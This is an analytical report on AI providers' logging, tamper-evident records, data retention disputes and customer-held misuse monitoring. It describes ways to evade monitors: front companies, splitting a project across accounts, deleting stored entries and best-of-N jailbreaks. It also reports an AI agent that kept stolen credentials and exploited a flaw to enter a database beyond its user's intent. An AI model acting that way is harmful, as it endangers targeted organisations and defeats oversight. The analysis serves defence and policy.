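A provider that keeps the only copy of a log can change a record, recompute every hash that depends on it and present a new tree that is internally consistent. The change can be detected only if someone outside the provider has saved an earlier root hash and later asks for proof that the current log is consistent with it. Crosby and Wallach treat the keeper of the log as untrusted and include frequent auditing in their definition of a tamper-evident log. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine behaves honestly until someone breaks into it, and concede that nothing protects entries written after that. Crosby and Wallach's assumption is the better one for an AI provider, since the log may contain records that embarrass the provider.

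A dishonest keeper could also show different people different versions of the log, each internally consistent. Certificate Transparency has the same weakness, and Laurie and colleagues say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Auditors can reduce the risk by comparing the roots they receive, or by insisting that the provider publish one root for everyone.

The hashes also don't prove that every event was logged. If a system never writes an entry, the tree can't show that it is missing, and Kamimura admits that the draft's matching test can't either. Customers could help by asking for proof that their own requests are in the log. If a provider left out 1% of a customer's requests at random, checking 300 of them would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. But a provider with something to hide wouldn't omit requests at random, and an attacker who got a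 dangerous answer has no reason to check.

Browsers can reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging in Certificate Transparency, so certificate authorities have good reason to log everything. AI logs lack this means of enforcement. A company's software could similarly reject any AI answer that arrived without a signed receipt. That would cover honest companies' traffic but not attackers', since an attacker would accept an answer without a receipt.

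An entry can also be false from the start. If the provider records a score of 65 when the classifier gave 83, the tree will preserve the wrong score. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an appropriate party has to verify the contents of each entry promptly, as well as check the cryptographic proofs. For a classifier score, that means rerunning the classifier on at least a sample of requests, which again requires their text.

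A provider that keeps these logs can still delete sensitive text. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete old events under agreed rules and prove that no other events were deleted. A provider could also store only the hash of each request in the tree and keep the text elsewhere, so that deleting the text on schedule leaves the proofs intact.

### What the companies record and show

Anthropic has built a similar record, but it tracks which staff have looked at a customer's data. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises that people can read stored conversations with Mythos-class models, which include Fable, only through a controlled path, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify".

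That protects customers against a reviewer who snoops and covers it up, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic itself could alter the log. "Tamper-proof" is also stronger than the research supports. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent changes to records that the keeper itself holds, and aim only to detect such changes.

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes an optional feature that lets customers see more. Each time a member of staff views covered content, the customer receives an entry with the message ID, the time, the department and a reason code, such as "safety_review". The entry can take up to two business days to arrive and does not identify the employee. Google Cloud has a similar service, and its *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* lists details about the person acting, such as their location, and reasons as specific as a support case number.

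In June 2026, Anthropic's feature was a plain feed that customers had to take on trust. Anthropic has since added a signed, append-only log in beta, which supports both kinds of proof described above and lets customers check them on their own computers. Anthropic has also changed what the entries cover. In June, it kept content beyond the normal period only after a person had reviewed it. Now an automated system can also trigger this longer retention, and the customer gets an entry either way. The list of reason codes, which Anthropic calls closed, has grown from two to four.

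The feature is available only to customers who request it and meet Anthropic's criteria. It covers the API and Claude Code used with an API key, but not Claude's consumer plans, Claude for Enterprise, access through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or companies that offer Claude to their own users.

More importantly for the engineer, the feed doesn't log what the classifiers do. If a classifier flagged the request and no person looked at it, the feed would stay empty. If a reviewer looked at it, the entry would give the reason for the review but not the reviewer's decision. An eligible customer can therefore prove that a member of the Safeguards team opened message 1234 on a certain Tuesday without knowing which rule the message broke.

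Both companies keep at least some of the missing information. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Customers with zero data retention can have their content excluded from those logs. Classifier outputs for these customers may stay in the logs, since OpenAI's guide lists them separately from prompts and responses, but the guide isn't explicit.

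The customer's view of a flagged request is much thinner:

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time and ID of the request | Yes | Yes, where an ID is available |
| Request class | Usually, on the API | Often, from the notice or error code |
| Classifier version, score and threshold | Not shown | Not shown |
| Path and answering model | Yes | A notice of extra checks or a block |
| Reviewer | Department only, with Access Transparency | Not shown |
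| Reviewer's reason | For looking, not for the decision | Not shown |

A customer could therefore find out what happened to a request but not whether the provider applied its rule correctly. The obvious fields to add are the classifier's score and the threshold. Showing them to users would help attackers probe the classifier, but an independent auditor could see them without that risk.

Customers can fill part of the gap. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes how a company's administrators can retrieve prompts, responses, tool calls, user identities and message IDs from covered sessions. If the engineer's employer saved these, it would have the text and Anthropic would have the score. They would need to combine these records to check the decision, and that would probably be enough.

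The public sees totals at most. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. It also counts 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. The public can't use these totals to judge whether a cybersecurity or biology flag was correct.

### What the law requires

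The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rule. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. EU lawmakers evidently thought that people would need the input itself to check a match.

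The rule applies to "high-risk" AI, which means AI put to listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. A general chat model isn't covered merely because it can write exploits. If a company turned a chat model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the rule would apply to that tool, and the company could legally become its provider. The rule would not normally cover the engineer's exchange with a coding assistant.

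According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules have also been postponed, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment that postponed them has been in force since July 27, 2026.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to document and report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. American state laws take a similar approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newest two.

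| Law | Main duty relevant to records | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Document and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
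| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 |

California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, covering cases such as harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrongly blocked request would never qualify, and a wrongly answered one would qualify only if severe harm followed. The state also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders might learn little from them.

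Neither the EU nor California requires a provider to record every routing decision a chat service makes, and the New York and Illinois duties, as those two summaries describe them, concern frameworks, incidents and audits. The laws may still lead providers to keep better records. A company with 72 hours to report an incident must be able to work out quickly which classifier was running. The Illinois audits could matter more, because if auditors test whether a developer follows its own published safeguards, they will need something very like the engineer's record for a sample of requests they choose.

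### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A 2026 lawsuit shows how outsiders try to examine an old flag when they have no agreed right to see the record. The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge that February. According to The Yeshiva World's *OPENAI SUED*, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had identified disturbing activity on the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier and that the company failed to alert the police. The case concerns violence rather than dual-use requests, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

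The dispute is about OpenAI allegedly not contacting the police, an omission that would not appear in a log of only blocks and suspensions. To judge the decision, an investigator would want to know what the classifier flagged, who reviewed it, what standard the company then had for contacting the police, and why the reviewer thought the account fell short of it. A decision to take no further action on a flag should therefore be recorded just as a block is, with the reviewer's name or code and the reason.

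British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the attacker's chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Eight months after the shooting, a regulator with legal powers was still in court over documents about how OpenAI had handled the case, and an engineer who has only the request ID of a blocked request has far less leverage to obtain records.

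## Who should hold the record: the dispute over data retention

British Columbia is asking for documents that OpenAI presumably has, but under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider has no stored text to review.

Anthropic and OpenAI both consider this a security problem, because some misuse shows only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be research, but together they may be the start of an attack. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue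 AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions during an operation against about 50 organisations.

A monitor can connect two requests only if some trace of the earlier one remains when the later one arrives, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The companies therefore agree on keeping something, but they disagree about how much to keep, how long to keep it, whose machines to keep it on and who may see it.

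How long data must be kept depends on the attack. An hour's data is enough to catch someone who sends 500 rewordings of a prompt in an hour. But if an intruder takes five steps, one every ten days, the attack spans 40 days, and a 30-day window would never hold all five steps.

### The provider keeps it: Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule requiring 30-day retention of traffic on Mythos-class models took effect on June 9, 2026. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new models. Consumers were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations could turn retention on for a single workspace, so a bank could in principle use Fable for ordinary code there and process client files with an older model in a workspace where retention stayed off. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

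Only a small group of approved reviewers can use the controlled, logged system for accessing stored conversations. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The 30-day limit therefore applies only to unflagged traffic, and a security firm whose normal work draws flags could have much of its text stored for far longer.

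The arrangement helps with detection because one system can compare requests from different customers, and a person can read a flagged conversation to confirm misuse or clear a false positive. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Its willingness to accept those risks suggests that it believed in the rule, but is weak evidence that the rule works. Anthropic's explanation of the policy gives no count of attacks that it found through stored data after single-request checks had missed them.

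Many businesses declined to use the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms among those unable to adopt them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, such firms told the company that adding a vendor that stores sensitive data means notifying their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal audit rules. They also said that some material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, may be open only to people the firm has trained and cleared. For these firms, it could be a breach if an Anthropic reviewer saw such material even once, however carefully Anthropic logged the access.

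Organizations outside regulated industries object too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have meant exposing its private questions.

In September, about three weeks after the risk report called retention "essential", Anthropic announced that customers would be able to hold the data themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1. Under ordinary ZDR, safeguards screen requests one at a time, so for those customers Anthropic gave up the cross-request monitoring it had called essential. It may have judged, plausibly, that large, known companies were unlikely to be attackers, but it lists the theft of such companies' credentials among the threats it worries about.

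### The customer keeps it: two designs

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September.

The two designs work in much the same way. Prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls, such as its account with Amazon or Google. The provider's software reads a stretch of this traffic and looks for patterns across requests. If it finds one, it issues an alert, and the customer's own security staff review the conversations that triggered it.

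| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | On infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI was also developing storage on its own systems | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
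| What a flag reveals | Approved reviewers can open the conversation | OpenAI gets the type of activity and its severity; the customer gets the full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider can still do | Read the content and act on it | Limit the customer on the strength of the signal | Block single requests; Anthropic's announcement describes no later step |
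| Main exceptions | Longer storage of flagged content or where the law requires it | Suspected child abuse images | None listed in the announcement |

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the company's side of the dispute. OpenAI's staff don't see the content even after a flag, but the company can use the signal to decide whether to restrict an account. A customer who disagrees can choose to send the relevant content with an appeal.

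Anthropic's system looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user wanted, such as by exploiting a flaw to enter an internal database. The customer should receive that alert because it owns the database and can stop the agent. The customer's security team can collect the Safety Cases in the software it already uses for other alerts, then look up the conversations in its own storage.

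The programme's name isn't enough to tell exactly what protection a company has. In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options that each customer could turn on. But Pogorelec, writing about the November beta, describes the bar on human review by Anthropic or a cloud provider as a general rule.

It is similarly unclear how long the data must be kept. The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that the 30-day requirement remains. Both would be true if 30 days is the minimum.

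### What it costs the customer

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and transfers. Storage is cheap. If a company sends a million requests a day, and each request and its answer take up 100 kilobytes, thirty days of traffic comes to 3 terabytes. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, storing that much costs about $70 a month before the other charges.

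The larger cost is staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs at regulated firms that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". If those million requests form 100,000 conversations and the monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, the company gets ten false alerts a day. At half an hour each, they take an analyst five hours to review. A large bank can easily absorb this, but a small firm with ZDR may have nobody to review the alerts.

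### Where the two rollouts stand

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By then it was already testing with customers including Microsoft and Databricks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. OpenAI now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option in its API data guide, which refers customers to a separate set-up guide and to the white paper. The data guide doesn't give the number of customers using the option.

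### OpenAI's four arrangements

The same guide shows that customer-held storage is one of several possibilities. The four main ones are:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps | Who can read it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | OpenAI's systems and reviewers | Applies unless OpenAI approves something else |
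| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or responses | Automated systems and the customer's staff | The customer applies and sets up its own storage |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, which may hold flagged content and a sample of other requests | Automated systems; people only if the law requires it | OpenAI, with written notice |
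| Safety Retention | Content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI's systems and reviewers | OpenAI, to investigate or prevent severe risks, with written notice |

Under the default, outside contractors may also read the content. OpenAI says it shares content with its contractors' review platform only after the content is flagged, and that the platform keeps samples only until the review ends.

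The last two arrangements matter most to anyone who relies on ZDR, because customers don't choose them. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, and then to keep some of those customers' content on those models. The August post described a way to "continue to offer ZDR", and OpenAI still offers it, but no approved customer can be certain of having it on the next model.

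An older option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps prompts and responses out of the monitoring logs. The main difference from ZDR is that customers can use features that need stored data, such as saved responses.

Consumers have none of the alternatives. OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, and Anthropic already retains conversations on Claude Free, Pro and Max. If the security engineer's employer has ZDR but the engineer repeats a work question from a personal account, the provider will store that second copy.

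### What "zero" leaves out

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when customers upload them. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, even under ZDR or Private Retention. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI notes that this requirement also applies to other frontier model companies, so Anthropic presumably needs a similar exception.

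Few people would object to this exception, but it shows that a provider can route a customer's private upload to a human reviewer under zero data retention. A policy and a contract keep the exception narrow, so customers who want to know whether it has widened have to keep reading the terms.

Most of the other exceptions concern features, so a company with a valid ZDR agreement could still leave copies of its data in several places, depending on which features its developers use. A request may fall under ZDR while a file attached to it doesn't, because Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also stores some cached data for up to 24 hours when a developer asks for structured output. OpenAI's services for fine-tuning, batch jobs and stored conversations aren't eligible for ZDR. Its models can also call tools run by other companies, which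 keep data under their own rules.

### When the customer is the attacker

Customer-held storage works best when the customer is honest and the attacker is someone else. If a thief uses credentials stolen from a bank, the bank wants to know and can cancel them. Customer-held storage also works against a dishonest employee, unless that employee is the person who reads the alerts.

A front company set up by attackers, however, would receive the warnings about its own activity, and nobody there would act on them. It would also learn which behaviour the monitor had flagged, perhaps in more detail than it would from an ordinary refusal.

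Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also receives a signal and can restrict the account. Anthropic says in its announcement that flags go directly to customers and that "their people take it from there", but it doesn't explain whether it gets a copy or what happens if a customer repeatedly ignores serious cases. Anthropic's ordinary classifiers still block individual requests, but the new layer exists because those classifiers miss some attacks.

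Both companies can also try to keep front companies from getting ZDR, which is available only to approved customers. By one engineer's account, a team that joins Anthropic's verification programme gives up any exemption from retention, so Anthropic can see the riskiest permitted work. An attacker who wants to hide their activity through ZDR would have to pass for an eligible enterprise, which is harder than opening an account with a stolen card. A state that already runs front companies for other purposes might still manage it.

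OpenAI's Safety Retention could help investigate a suspect customer because it lets staff read flagged content. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. Honest customers need that notice, though it would also warn a guilty customer to leave. The notice may still end the misuse on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would not get the evidence.

A malicious customer who controls the storage might delete or alter entries before the monitor reads them, or withdraw the key. The provider could detect missing or changed entries by keeping a hash of each exchange and comparing it with what the monitor reads, and it could stop serving a customer whose storage it can't read. Neither company's announcement describes such a check.

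Misuse spread across several customers may be the hardest to catch. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among its reasons for the new system, and Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts". This is feasible within one customer's storage. But if two front companies split a project, each half sits in a separate store under a separate key, and if both halves look harmless, there are no alerts to compare. The problem is worse when Amazon runs the monitoring for one company and Google for the other. Central storage with Anthropic is clearly better here, although the June rule also left the data of Bedrock and Google Cloud customers with those providers.

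### Acting on a signal without the content

Suppose Private Safety Processing reports serious cyber misuse by a bank, and OpenAI restricts the bank's access. The bank replies that its own team was running an authorised test. OpenAI has a category, a severity level and the bank's explanation. It can't read the exchange that led to the restriction, so it can't judge whether its own software made a mistake.

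The bank can settle the matter by sharing the conversation, and often it will. But the firms that most want this system want it because some of their text can't go to outsiders. A law firm whose flagged conversation contains a client's privileged documents may have to choose between the client's confidentiality and its own appeal. It could perhaps share a redacted version, though OpenAI would then have to trust the redaction.

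Gogia thinks Anthropic's approach gives the vendor enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI's gives the vendor only the alert and leaves the case with the customer. He considers OpenAI's architecture entirely workable, since security products have relied on derived indicators for a generation, and says verification is the difficult part. He also points out that OpenAI doesn't claim its system is a forensic record for the enterprise, and that it isn't one, so the customer has to reconstruct what happened.

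The provider also loses a way to learn from its monitor's mistakes. Suppose the monitor issues 100 alerts and 80 are false. Customers contest half of the false ones and none of the true ones. The provider hears about 40 errors and might conclude that 40% of its alerts are wrong, when the real figure is 80%. A reviewer who read all 100 conversations would find the right number. Customers could correct this by marking every alert as true or false and returning only the totals, without revealing any text. A dishonest customer would mark all of its alerts false, but a few such customers would hardly affect the average.

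### Whether reading by software is private

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the sharpest criticism of both systems. It argues that promising that employees can't see the data is different from promising that the company's systems can't. Software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. According to the article, privacy is strongest when the provider can't access the data at all, and neither system offers that. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board. Amazon stores some of this data and sells access to Claude, so it doesn't obviously benefit from the criticism.

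Customer-held keys don't remove this objection. In OpenAI's existing key-management feature, which is separate from Private Safety Processing, the customer's key service manages a master key, and OpenAI generates the key for the data. The customer can add restrictions, but according to OpenAI's set-up instructions, OpenAI must still be able to call the encrypt and decrypt operations. The customer can use the master key to cut off access, but OpenAI's software can still read the text while the service is running, as any system that scans text for misuse must.

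Automated review solves most of the problem for a bank worried about a stranger reading its merger plan, but it helps much less if the bank is worried about theft, a court order or a later change in what the software looks for. The article criticizes both companies for not disclosing their exact criteria for unsafe activity, so customers can't tell what the software looks for today either.

In the New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never kept their data. Under the new systems, a copy exists in the customer's storage. Neither company has said whether a party suing the AI company could obtain that copy. A party suing the customer could presumably request it through ordinary discovery.

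Hardware may narrow the gap between the two promises. In confidential computing, a processor handles data in a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. Under IBM's definition, one of several collected by the privacy think tank FPF (2024), even the cloud provider can't see the contents. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the hardware produce signed evidence of which program is running inside. The customer's key service could then release the key only to an inspected version of the monitor, and that version could be built so that it can send out only a category and a severity level.

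OpenAI is exploring these methods. Tetali, the engineer who leads the company's work on private infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. The talk's abstract also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a serious problem for misuse detection because, with attestation, each new version of a classifier would need fresh approval. Customers who approve every update without checking it are again relying on trust in the provider, but waiting for an inspection may leave them running an outdated monitor during an attack.

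### What data-protection law asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any personal data in these conversations, such as a patient's history or a bank client's name. Its principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its principle of storage limitation forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, but the regulation doesn't set a general time limit in days.

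Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate purpose, and keeping text for 30 days may be necessary for it, so CX Today goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data under Anthropic's June rule violates GDPR requirements. The Next Web is more accurate in calling storage by the provider awkward to sign off under the regulation. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, similarly tells OpenAI's European customers to assess whether the company's 30-day period and safety exception meet the GDPR's storage limit.

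A customer would want to know why the retention period is 30 days rather than seven, and why the provider needs the full text when a fingerprint of each prompt and a risk score might be enough. Anthropic's published reasons explain why it needs to keep data for some period, but not why it needs 30 days. The best justification would be a table showing how many known attacks the monitor catches with retention periods of different lengths. If seven days caught nearly as many as 30, the longer period would be hard to defend.

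The provider's legal duties also depend on whose purpose the monitoring serves. Under the GDPR, a processor handles data on a customer's instructions, while a controller decides why and how to use it and has wider duties. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2024) counted abuse monitoring among the services it provided as a processor. That description fits when a customer wants help finding stolen credentials, but less well when the provider requires monitoring that the customer would rather do without. A regulator might see the provider as a controller for the monitoring it requires.

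Automated reading counts as processing under the GDPR, so having no human reviewers doesn't exempt either system. It does make the monitoring less intrusive, which helps show that it is proportionate. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such systems might help firms comply with the GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA, depending on the details and on guidance from regulators.

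A firm that buys the service clearly gains when the text moves from Anthropic's storage to its own. The people named in the firm's documents may see it differently. A hospital patient, for example, may compare the new system with plain zero data retention (ZDR). Unless the hospital was already logging its prompts, the new system creates a 30-day copy that didn't exist before and makes the hospital responsible for protecting it.

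### Measuring whether detection suffers

None of these arguments shows how much misuse customer-held storage would miss. The companies could find out by planting attacks. A red team would run several hundred multi-session campaigns on test accounts, mixed with ordinary traffic, and the provider would put the same campaigns through three set-ups:

- checks on single requests only, as under plain ZDR;
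- 30 days of central storage, with human review of flags;
- customer-held storage, with automated monitoring and review by the customer.

For each set-up, the provider would publish the share of campaigns caught at the same rate of false alerts, how long detection took, and whether anyone stopped the campaign before it succeeded. The last measure is essential because an attack can succeed while the alert sits in a customer's queue. If central storage catches 90% of campaigns and customer-held storage 80%, a test with about 200 independent campaigns in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Running the same campaigns through every set-up would probably require fewer.

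Outside research groups could run the test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Such groups could plant campaigns without reading any real customer's text. They should report results separately for stolen credentials, front companies and projects divided between several customers. Otherwise, if nine in ten planted campaigns used stolen credentials, a system that caught all of those and none of the others would score 90%.
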